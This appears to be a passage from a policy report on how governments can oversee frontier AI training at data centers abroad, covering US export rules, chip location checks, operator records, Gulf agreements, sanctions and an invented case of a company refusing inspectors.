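Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each fits on 16 H100s, so 758 chips could run about 47 copies, and each copy could work on many tasks at once. The rule strictly limits training large models but allows a good deal of research with existing ones.

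### Five countries and the American exemption

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers there will pass chips on to prohibited users. When deciding on a license, it considers each country's export controls and how well the country cooperates with American enforcement. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

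Recipients in the five countries need no license if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must send BIS a report by the first business day of the month after each transaction. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

These reports could be very useful for overseeing American companies abroad. An official who knows the number of chips and their TPP doesn't need to estimate computing power from cooling fans or a grid connection. But the reports go to an export agency that has no duty to oversee AI research, and US law generally keeps such filings confidential. The reports cover new transactions, so chips that arrived before the rule may never appear in them. They also don't describe what the company trains.

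American companies may not keep this freedom. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the president has recently talked about restricting their data centers abroad, though it is unclear whether this will lead to a policy.

### The end of the validated-user program

The November rule also ended a program that placed more requirements on data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the program in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) to let approved data centers in certain countries receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the operators accepted reporting duties, and BIS published the name and location of every approved site, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. Companies in the wider validated-user program must also let American officials visit them.

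In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added company-wide approvals. The Bureau of Industry and Security required approved companies to give 60 days' notice before building data centers in a new country. Approved companies from the United States and its close allies could also place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside those countries.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule formally repeals it, including the approvals for data centers and an export control on the weights of powerful models. Nobody can tell how well the 2025 conditions would have worked, because the government never enforced them. But they required 60 days' notice of a new site, so an overseer would have known about the site before construction began. Nothing in the new rule replaces that notice.

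Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that the government still required customer checks similar to the old ones in agreements with particular countries and in individual cases. Such conditions can be stricter than a general rule, but they are harder for outsiders to track.

### Megaspeed and the on-site check

NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments about their investigation of Megaspeed, a data center company with headquarters in Singapore and facilities in Malaysia. In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. It asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. American officials then carried out an "on-site, in-person, end-use check"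 at the company and interviewed its chief executive. A criminal investigation began in 2025, and by June of that year Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

Nobody has publicly established that Megaspeed broke the law. The company says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. The two departments promise to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any. According to press reports, US intelligence officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for China. NPR has not verified these reports, and even if true, they wouldn't show who used the chips.

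The case does show that American officials can get inside a foreign data center company, presumably with the consent of the company and of Singapore. Sales records also helped officials investigate the company and gave Nvidia a list of customers to reconsider. Nvidia stopped further sales, but that couldn't switch off the chips Megaspeed already had.

The statement omits what the officials found, so readers can't judge how much the visit achieved. A traditional end-use check establishes whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Under the new rule, the operator could be breaking the law even if every chip is in the right place, so inspectors would also have to see customer contracts and records of use.

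### How much Chinese companies rent

The amount of computing power Chinese companies rent abroad is hard to measure because rental contracts are often secret. Import figures for Southeast Asia suggest it is large, but they don't separate Chinese customers from American and local ones.

Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, believes that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centers than other Chinese developers, some of which combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all foreign computing power. If that time depended only on computing power, this would mean that Moonshot gets at least half of its computing power abroad. This estimate is very rough because it relies on one unnamed person's claim, and a company that wants the rule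 relaxed has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it was behind schedule. One of Reuters's unnamed sources said the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. The rule can't have caused much of the original delay, since it had been in force for only a week and existing customers had 90 days to adjust. American companies had also been stopping Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thinks losing access to those outputs affects smaller updates first, while the loss of rented computing power will mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, the rule's effects should become visible later in 2027.

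### Location checks built into chips

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

- maximum distance = 200 kilometers per millisecond × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

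If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds over fiber, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Radio signals travel faster, but even a radio link would raise that limit only to 1,500 kilometers. Mainland China and the island of Hainan are more than 1,800 kilometers away, so the chip can't be there. Someone trying to cheat can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

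The method distinguishes Malaysia from China well but southern Malaysia from Singapore poorly. It would fail if someone extracted the key from a chip. An owner could also disconnect the chip from the internet, so the rules would have to specify what happens when a chip stops responding. This is a particular problem at isolated sites, where operators have a good reason to stay offline.

In 2025 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, and Nvidia announced optional software that lets operators track their own chips. Other governments may object. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied that they existed. A host state could reasonably worry that a foreign government that can locate its chips will next want to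 disable them.

For a remote site, location checks would help most when a company moves chips to a place that nobody knows about. They don't show who uses the chips or for what. If a developer in Beijing rents chips in Malaysia, the chips would pass every check because they are where they should be.

### Operators as record keepers and enforcers

An operator that rents out computing power has some of the information that a location check lacks, including who pays, how many chips the customer has and for how long. It can use the chip count and rental period to calculate whether the customer could have passed 10^26 operations, without looking at the model. It may also be able to guess the kind of work, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while a public service's traffic rises and falls with its users' activity. The operator can also shut off the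 customer's access within minutes.

Governments have started to use chip sales to regulate data center operators. In January 2026 BIS changed its rules for chip sales to China and required recipients there to check their customers and block remote access by barred users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten now advises data centers elsewhere to get written statements about what customers will train and to keep a running total of each customer group's computing power across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that allow audits, suspension and termination. A regulator overseeing research could use the same records to find large training runs. Since American companies run many of the most expensive data centers abroad, the United States could often give orders directly to the operator.

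Operators have reasons to overlook what their customers do. A single AI company can account for most of a data center's income, and an operator that reports it may lose the contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need, especially about their customers' customers. Customers can also encrypt their work, and many would leave an operator that insisted on reading it. So operators can probably keep reliable records of quantities, but they are poor judges of whether an experiment is dangerous.

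The method works only if the operator and the customer are different companies, because a company that owns and runs its own data center would be checking itself.

### Arguments over the rule

Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since September 2026.) The location of a company's headquarters is a sensible test for that purpose, and it is much easier to establish than what a model can do. BIS never claimed to be supervising research, and the test is an odd way to choose targets for AI oversight. A Chinese company needs a license to rent 800 chips for a harmless model, while an American one can use a hundred times as many for dangerous research.

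The reply is fair, but it also means that the rule does not provide oversight of remote sites in general. A government could keep the rule's mechanisms but change what triggers them, for example by requiring a report from anyone who uses exported chips to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Given the doubts about BIS's authority, that would probably need a new law.

Another objection is that the checks depend on what customers tell operators. A restricted company can rent through an intermediary with respectable owners, and a plausible false answer may satisfy everyone in the chain. The presumption of knowledge helps when a customer stays silent but not when it lies. Still, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year, so an operator has good reason to ask where a small, unknown firm gets the money. Prosecutors can also use false statements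 later. The checks will probably catch careless customers and make evasion more expensive for determined ones.

The rule may also push Chinese developers toward other chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek already work with the Chinese company Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs, and says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough of them. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

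Supporters of the rule can reply that Chinese companies were moving to Chinese chips anyway, and that a delay of a year or two is valuable when AI advances this fast. But oversight becomes harder later, because every site that switches to Huawei chips leaves the American system of licenses, supplier reports and customer checks, and would also escape any location checks built into American chips.

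### The invented case: 94 times the threshold

In this invented case, the California company's Malaysian site has about 71,000 H100-class chips.

| | At the threshold | The invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate TPP | 12 million | About 1.12 billion |
| H100-class chips | 758 | 71,000 |
| Time to 10^26 operations | 10.6 years | 41 days |

The hypothetical site has about 94 times the threshold, but the company needs no license to use it. The remote-access control doesn't apply because the user is American. The license requirement for Malaysia doesn't apply because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is headquartered in California. A location check would find every chip where it should be. Because the company operates the site itself, no outside business keeps records of its work.

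The company needs no license to train a secret model on the whole site, though it would need one to let a Chinese customer use about 1.1% of it.

An official could still learn something from the exporter's monthly reports, provided the chips arrived after 19 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If this becomes law, Malaysia and the United States would each have a figure for the chips at the invented site, and comparing the two would reveal any that one country had missed. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's risk summaries, would not automatically get either figure.

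In return for the exemption, the US government could also require the monthly report to state whether the recipient plans to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The chip supplier wouldn't know this, but it could ask the California company, much as suppliers must already ask data centers about their customers.

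## Agreements with the host state, and sanctions when a site refuses

A home state can't inspect a site abroad without the host government's consent. It has the most leverage to get that consent before the site opens, while the host still wants the chips and the investment. Once the site is open, the home state can do little more than withhold the next delivery of chips.

### What two governments can settle in advance

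An agreement should specify how the operator protects the chips and model weights, who may use the chips, what the operator reports, how soon both governments hear about an accident, and who may enter the site and with how much notice.

Entry looks like the hardest point to agree on, because it puts foreign officials to work on the host's territory, though governments do accept this for narrow purposes. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* mentions a facility in Abu Dhabi where American customs officers carry out inspections and enforce US law. The officers check travelers before they fly to the United States, so the travelers avoid a queue on arrival. That convenience probably helped persuade the UAE to agree.

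A host can also agree to keep certain work off its territory. In a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and got access to American nuclear technology in return. An AI agreement could ban training runs above a certain size unless both governments had been notified.

### The Gulf agreements

The main examples of agreements with host states about AI sites are those the United States has made with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but the governments have published few of the terms.

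The first was formally a contract between companies. In April 2024 Microsoft and G42, the UAE's leading AI company, announced a $1.5 billion partnership. Microsoft (2024) described it as backed by binding assurances to the US and UAE governments about the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI".

The two governments made their own agreement in May 2025. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, only a few paragraphs long, announces a 1-gigawatt data center, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, that will meet "robust US security standards". It also provides for a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington added that approved Emirati organizations would be subject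 to regular audits, outside validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments", an arrangement he called a Regulated Technology Environment.

The working group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, ten months after the agreement, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. By then G42's controlled environment was operating, and its agreed requirements included NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls for computer systems.

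In November 2025 the US government let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't list them. A policy memo from the Middle East Institute, a research institute in Washington, suggested publishing them. Even less is public about the Saudi side. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says a memorandum gives Saudi Arabia access to American AI systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. Washington Technology asked the White House for more and was told no further details were available (*US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement*, 2025).

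The most precise public terms are in an export rule of July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It lists the organizations in the UAE that can receive advanced chips without a license:

- Government agencies, including the armed forces.
- G42 and its cloud division Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

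Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

Some often-repeated terms of agreements with host states do not appear in any published text. The UAE can reportedly import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, but the published framework does not include these figures. G42's share would be 100,000 chips a year, nearly three times the number it was approved to receive in November 2025.

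### Preventing diversion or overseeing research

| Subject | What is public about the UAE terms | What oversight of research would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Security | US standards, audits and outside validation | Little more, if the standards cover model weights |
| Reporting | Duties exist, but their content is unpublished | Large training runs, internal use and test results |
| Entry | "Active oversight" by both governments | A written right to enter at short notice |
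| Incident notice | No published deadline | A deadline that covers loss of control as well as theft |
| Users | A list of approved recipients | Rules on what approved users may do |

The public terms are almost entirely about who gets the chips. Al Otaiba says the aim is to prevent "diversion or unauthorized access", and the July rule places no condition on what anyone trains. Good security also helps with safety, since nobody can oversee a stolen model. But an American company on the approved list could run dangerous experiments in Abu Dhabi without breaking any public term. The assurances on "responsible" AI in Microsoft's contract with G42 might go further, though the public descriptions don't define that word.

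G42 is piloting a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that the UAE Embassy says uses cryptography to track every workload on G42's clusters and lets American partners see in real time whether the users are authorized. A system that records every workload could also flag any training run above 10^26 operations without revealing what the model learned. But G42 adopted the system voluntarily, and the embassy is not a neutral judge of how well it works. The descriptions also mention only G42's clusters, and the American companies' own sites would need the same monitoring.

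Ownership also affects how much officials need an agreement with the host state. In November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, and up to 200,000 of them will go to data centers there that American companies own, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). American officials could question the parent companies about those chips. For the rest, which go to a Qatari state company, they depend on the agreement.

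### What the host state wants

Host states mostly want investment and a place in the AI industry. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) describes Saudi Arabia's contribution as land, energy and location. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). A government that invests in a company has a reason not to find anything wrong at its site, which makes the host an awkward partner for an overseer.

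The main objection is sovereignty. Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and didn't know whether registering in an American state would satisfy it or whether G42 would have to sell a majority of its shares.

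If G42 became an American company, the United States could oversee it more easily, partly because the CLOUD Act would then cover the data it stores abroad. But G42 sells computing to governments that want to keep their data out of foreign control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that the change would "fatally compromise the core pitch". A host state could more easily accept inspections by both governments, because the company would keep its nationality.

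Host states also worry about depending on foreign companies and the US government. In November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad, according to *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (The National, 2026). A host that has spent billions on power lines and buildings could lose its tenants because of a decision made in another country. Chiara Spina of the business school Insead told the newspaper that the UAE could gain an advantage from data centers that "proved to be extremely safe". If customers and the US government reward safety, strict inspection may be in the host's interest.

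Some American critics also object that such sites are in a conflict-prone region. Two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by The National (2025), called moving data centers there a "major unforced error." In March 2026 attacks damaged two of Amazon's data center zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept in only one zone there. An agreement should therefore require copies of logs and safety records in a second country.

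### Sanctions against a company that sells nothing from the site

An agreement is of little use if a site can refuse without consequence. Most penalties in AI law are designed for companies that have customers to lose, and some of them have much less effect on a site that only does research.

**Corrective orders.** Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a company to meet its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. Withdrawal has no effect on a model that was never on sale. An order to change safeguards could still help if the act covers the model, but officials without access can't tell whether the company obeyed.

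The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million. Because the limit is based on the whole company's turnover, it is no lower when the site that refuses has no sales. A well-funded laboratory with no products would risk only €15 million, a small part of the cost of a frontier model.

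American state fines are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site uses $1 million of electricity in about five days.

Daily fines put more pressure on a company that waits. In the early 1980s an American court fined the commodity trader Marc Rich's Swiss company $50,000 a day for withholding documents in Switzerland, and the company eventually paid about $21 million. Swiss authorities seized some of the documents to keep them from leaving the country, which is a good reason to agree with the host state on access to records in advance.

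Excluding a company from a market doesn't directly affect a model that the company uses only internally. It could work if a law made the sale of the company's other products depend on access to its research sites, much as American drug regulators can reject foreign trial data they can't check. The EU's power to restrict a model doesn't go that far. Such a law would also hurt customers who had nothing to do with the refusal, so governments might hesitate to use it.

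Cutting off chip supply is probably the strongest economic sanction against a research site, because a site depends on suppliers more than on customers. American authorities can take away a company's export privileges or put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that need a license for American goods. An article on Mondaq gives the civil penalty for an export violation as about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. For an illegal shipment of 71,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each, the penalty would be about $3.6 billion.

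Export penalties require a violation, and refusing a safety inspection breaks no export rule unless a license or an agreement made access a condition. To add a foreign organization to the Entity List, the U.S. government needs only reasonable cause to believe that the organization is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Neither penalties nor listing disables the chips that the site already has.

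**Personal liability.** Criminal violations of export rules can carry up to 20 years in prison. The threat works even if the company sells nothing, and most managers of an American company live within reach of American courts. But criminal cases are rare and usually require proof of intent, so executives may prefer not to know what happens at the site, as Philip Morris arranged in Cologne. After the Enron scandal, Congress dealt with a similar problem by making chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. AI law could require a named executive to sign each report on internal research.

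### The Claude Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5 offline within about a day. Anthropic had released it on a Tuesday, and by Friday nobody could use it. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a discussion recorded shortly afterwards, traces this to a private "is-informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. The apparent trigger was a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive had raised with the administration by phone.

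The letter restricted access by foreigners, including those in the United States. Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on chip controls, said in the discussion that Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality to keep the service running for Americans. The restriction presumably also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have been working on the model.

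McGuire accepted that powerful models need regulation but called the government's approach reactive and chaotic. The letter was not public, so outsiders couldn't tell what it prohibited or how its legal basis worked. The administration had declined to enforce earlier export controls on models before suddenly imposing its own, and its standards for evaluating models were classified. McGuire also found it absurd that Canadians lost access to the model while loopholes still let advanced chips reach China. He had worked on the earlier controls under President Biden, so he wasn't a neutral critic, but his complaint about secrecy is hard to answer because the government could have acted just as fast and published its reasons a few days later.

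The same kind of letter could hamper a remote site by barring staff abroad from using a model, or by stopping the parent company from sending weights to its subsidiary. It would be weaker against a model that the subsidiary trained itself, because nothing would have to leave the United States. Compliance would also be harder to see than it was when Claude Fable 5 disappeared, because outsiders wouldn't notice whether a company had stopped using an internal model.

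### International verification and shared sites

A home state can pressure its own companies but has much less influence over companies from another country, so several proposals would have countries check each other.

The least demanding agreements would verify compliance with agreed rules and leave the companies in charge of their research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to monitor large-scale AI work, including security features in chips, separate devices attached to the chips, and programs for whistleblowers. Overlapping checks make sense because a country would have to defeat several at once to cheat. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

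MIRI, the institute that favors a halt to the most dangerous work, has drafted a much stricter treaty. It would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. This would deal with remote sites thoroughly, but it would also end most frontier development.

Other proposals, such as Hogarth's island, would move the research itself to a shared site. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed another version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Companies would have to give up their most valuable work, and the shared laboratory's staff would need oversight too.

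| Proposal | What companies would have to do | Who would inspect | If one capable state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified rules | Declare large runs and accept monitoring of chips | Other member states or a joint body | Members can still check each other, but may loosen the rules to keep up |
| Strict limit on training | Stop frontier training and move chips to monitored sites | An international body | The outsider could take the lead, so members would have to cut off its chips or threaten it |
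| Single shared laboratory | Hand over frontier research | The member governments | The laboratory loses its monopoly and becomes one competitor among several |

Holdouts have damaged some efforts at nuclear control more than others. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful, although India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built nuclear weapons. Most members still kept their promises, probably because those three countries threatened only some of them. An AI system that gave one country a large economic or military lead would worry almost everyone, so a single capable holdout could do more damage to an AI treaty than those three did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

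A home state and a host state could jointly supervise one company's data center, with inspectors from both and shared records, even if other sites exist elsewhere. The UAE's promise of oversight by both governments is a small step toward this. Joint supervision would not stop a race between countries, but it would combine the home state's authority over the company with the host state's authority over the building.

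### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China would have to take part in any agreement that limited the most advanced AI, and their talks are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The system was not yet operating by 16 November, and the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said the two governments would use that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

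None of this includes inspections. A warning system also depends on what each government learns from its own companies. If an American company hid an accident at a site in Asia, the US government would have nothing to pass on.

The United States is building a group of partners. In November it signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine countries, including Singapore, Qatar and the UAE. They agreed to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia did not sign. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, so a verification system that grew out of this group would probably start without China.

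### The invented case: the company refuses access

In this invented case, the California company locks out its private evaluators halfway through a training run and turns officials away. Suppose that no agreement between the United States and Malaysia gives anyone a right of entry. Locking out the evaluators may break a contract, but it doesn't by itself violate SB 53. Officials could take these steps, starting with the mildest:

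1. California's attorney general tells the company to preserve its logs and every version of the weights. The evaluators secure the copies they already hold in California.
2. If reports are missing or false, the attorney general sues. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of $500 million in revenue, but the lawsuit lets the state demand documents from the parent company.
3. The US government uses export law to require a license for further chips and perhaps for transfers of weights. It could send the letter within a day, although the company might challenge its legal basis.
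4. Malaysia inspects the site under whatever powers its own law gives it, or limits the site's power.
5. The US government puts the subsidiary on the Entity List, which makes spare parts and new chips hard to get.
6. Prosecutors charge managers who lied to federal officials, and a court can jail those who defy its orders.

The order would have to change if the danger were urgent. The hypothetical run takes about 41 days, so a lawsuit would probably still be in its early stages when the model passed 10^26 operations. Only Malaysia could stop the installed chips without the company's help. Cutting the supply from 100 megawatts to 10 would make a full run take ten times as long, but 10 megawatts still supports about 7,100 chips, enough to run more than 400 copies of a finished model with one trillion weights. To stop the research, Malaysia would have to cut all power to the chips and leave only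 enough for the storage that holds the logs.

A power cut would also warn the invented company, which could copy the weights elsewhere within minutes if it had any notice. The two governments would therefore do best to act at the same moment, with the United States ordering the company not to move the weights and Malaysia ordering the power cut. If the company had already sent a copy to rented servers in a third country, neither order would stop that copy from running, and officials would need that country's help too.
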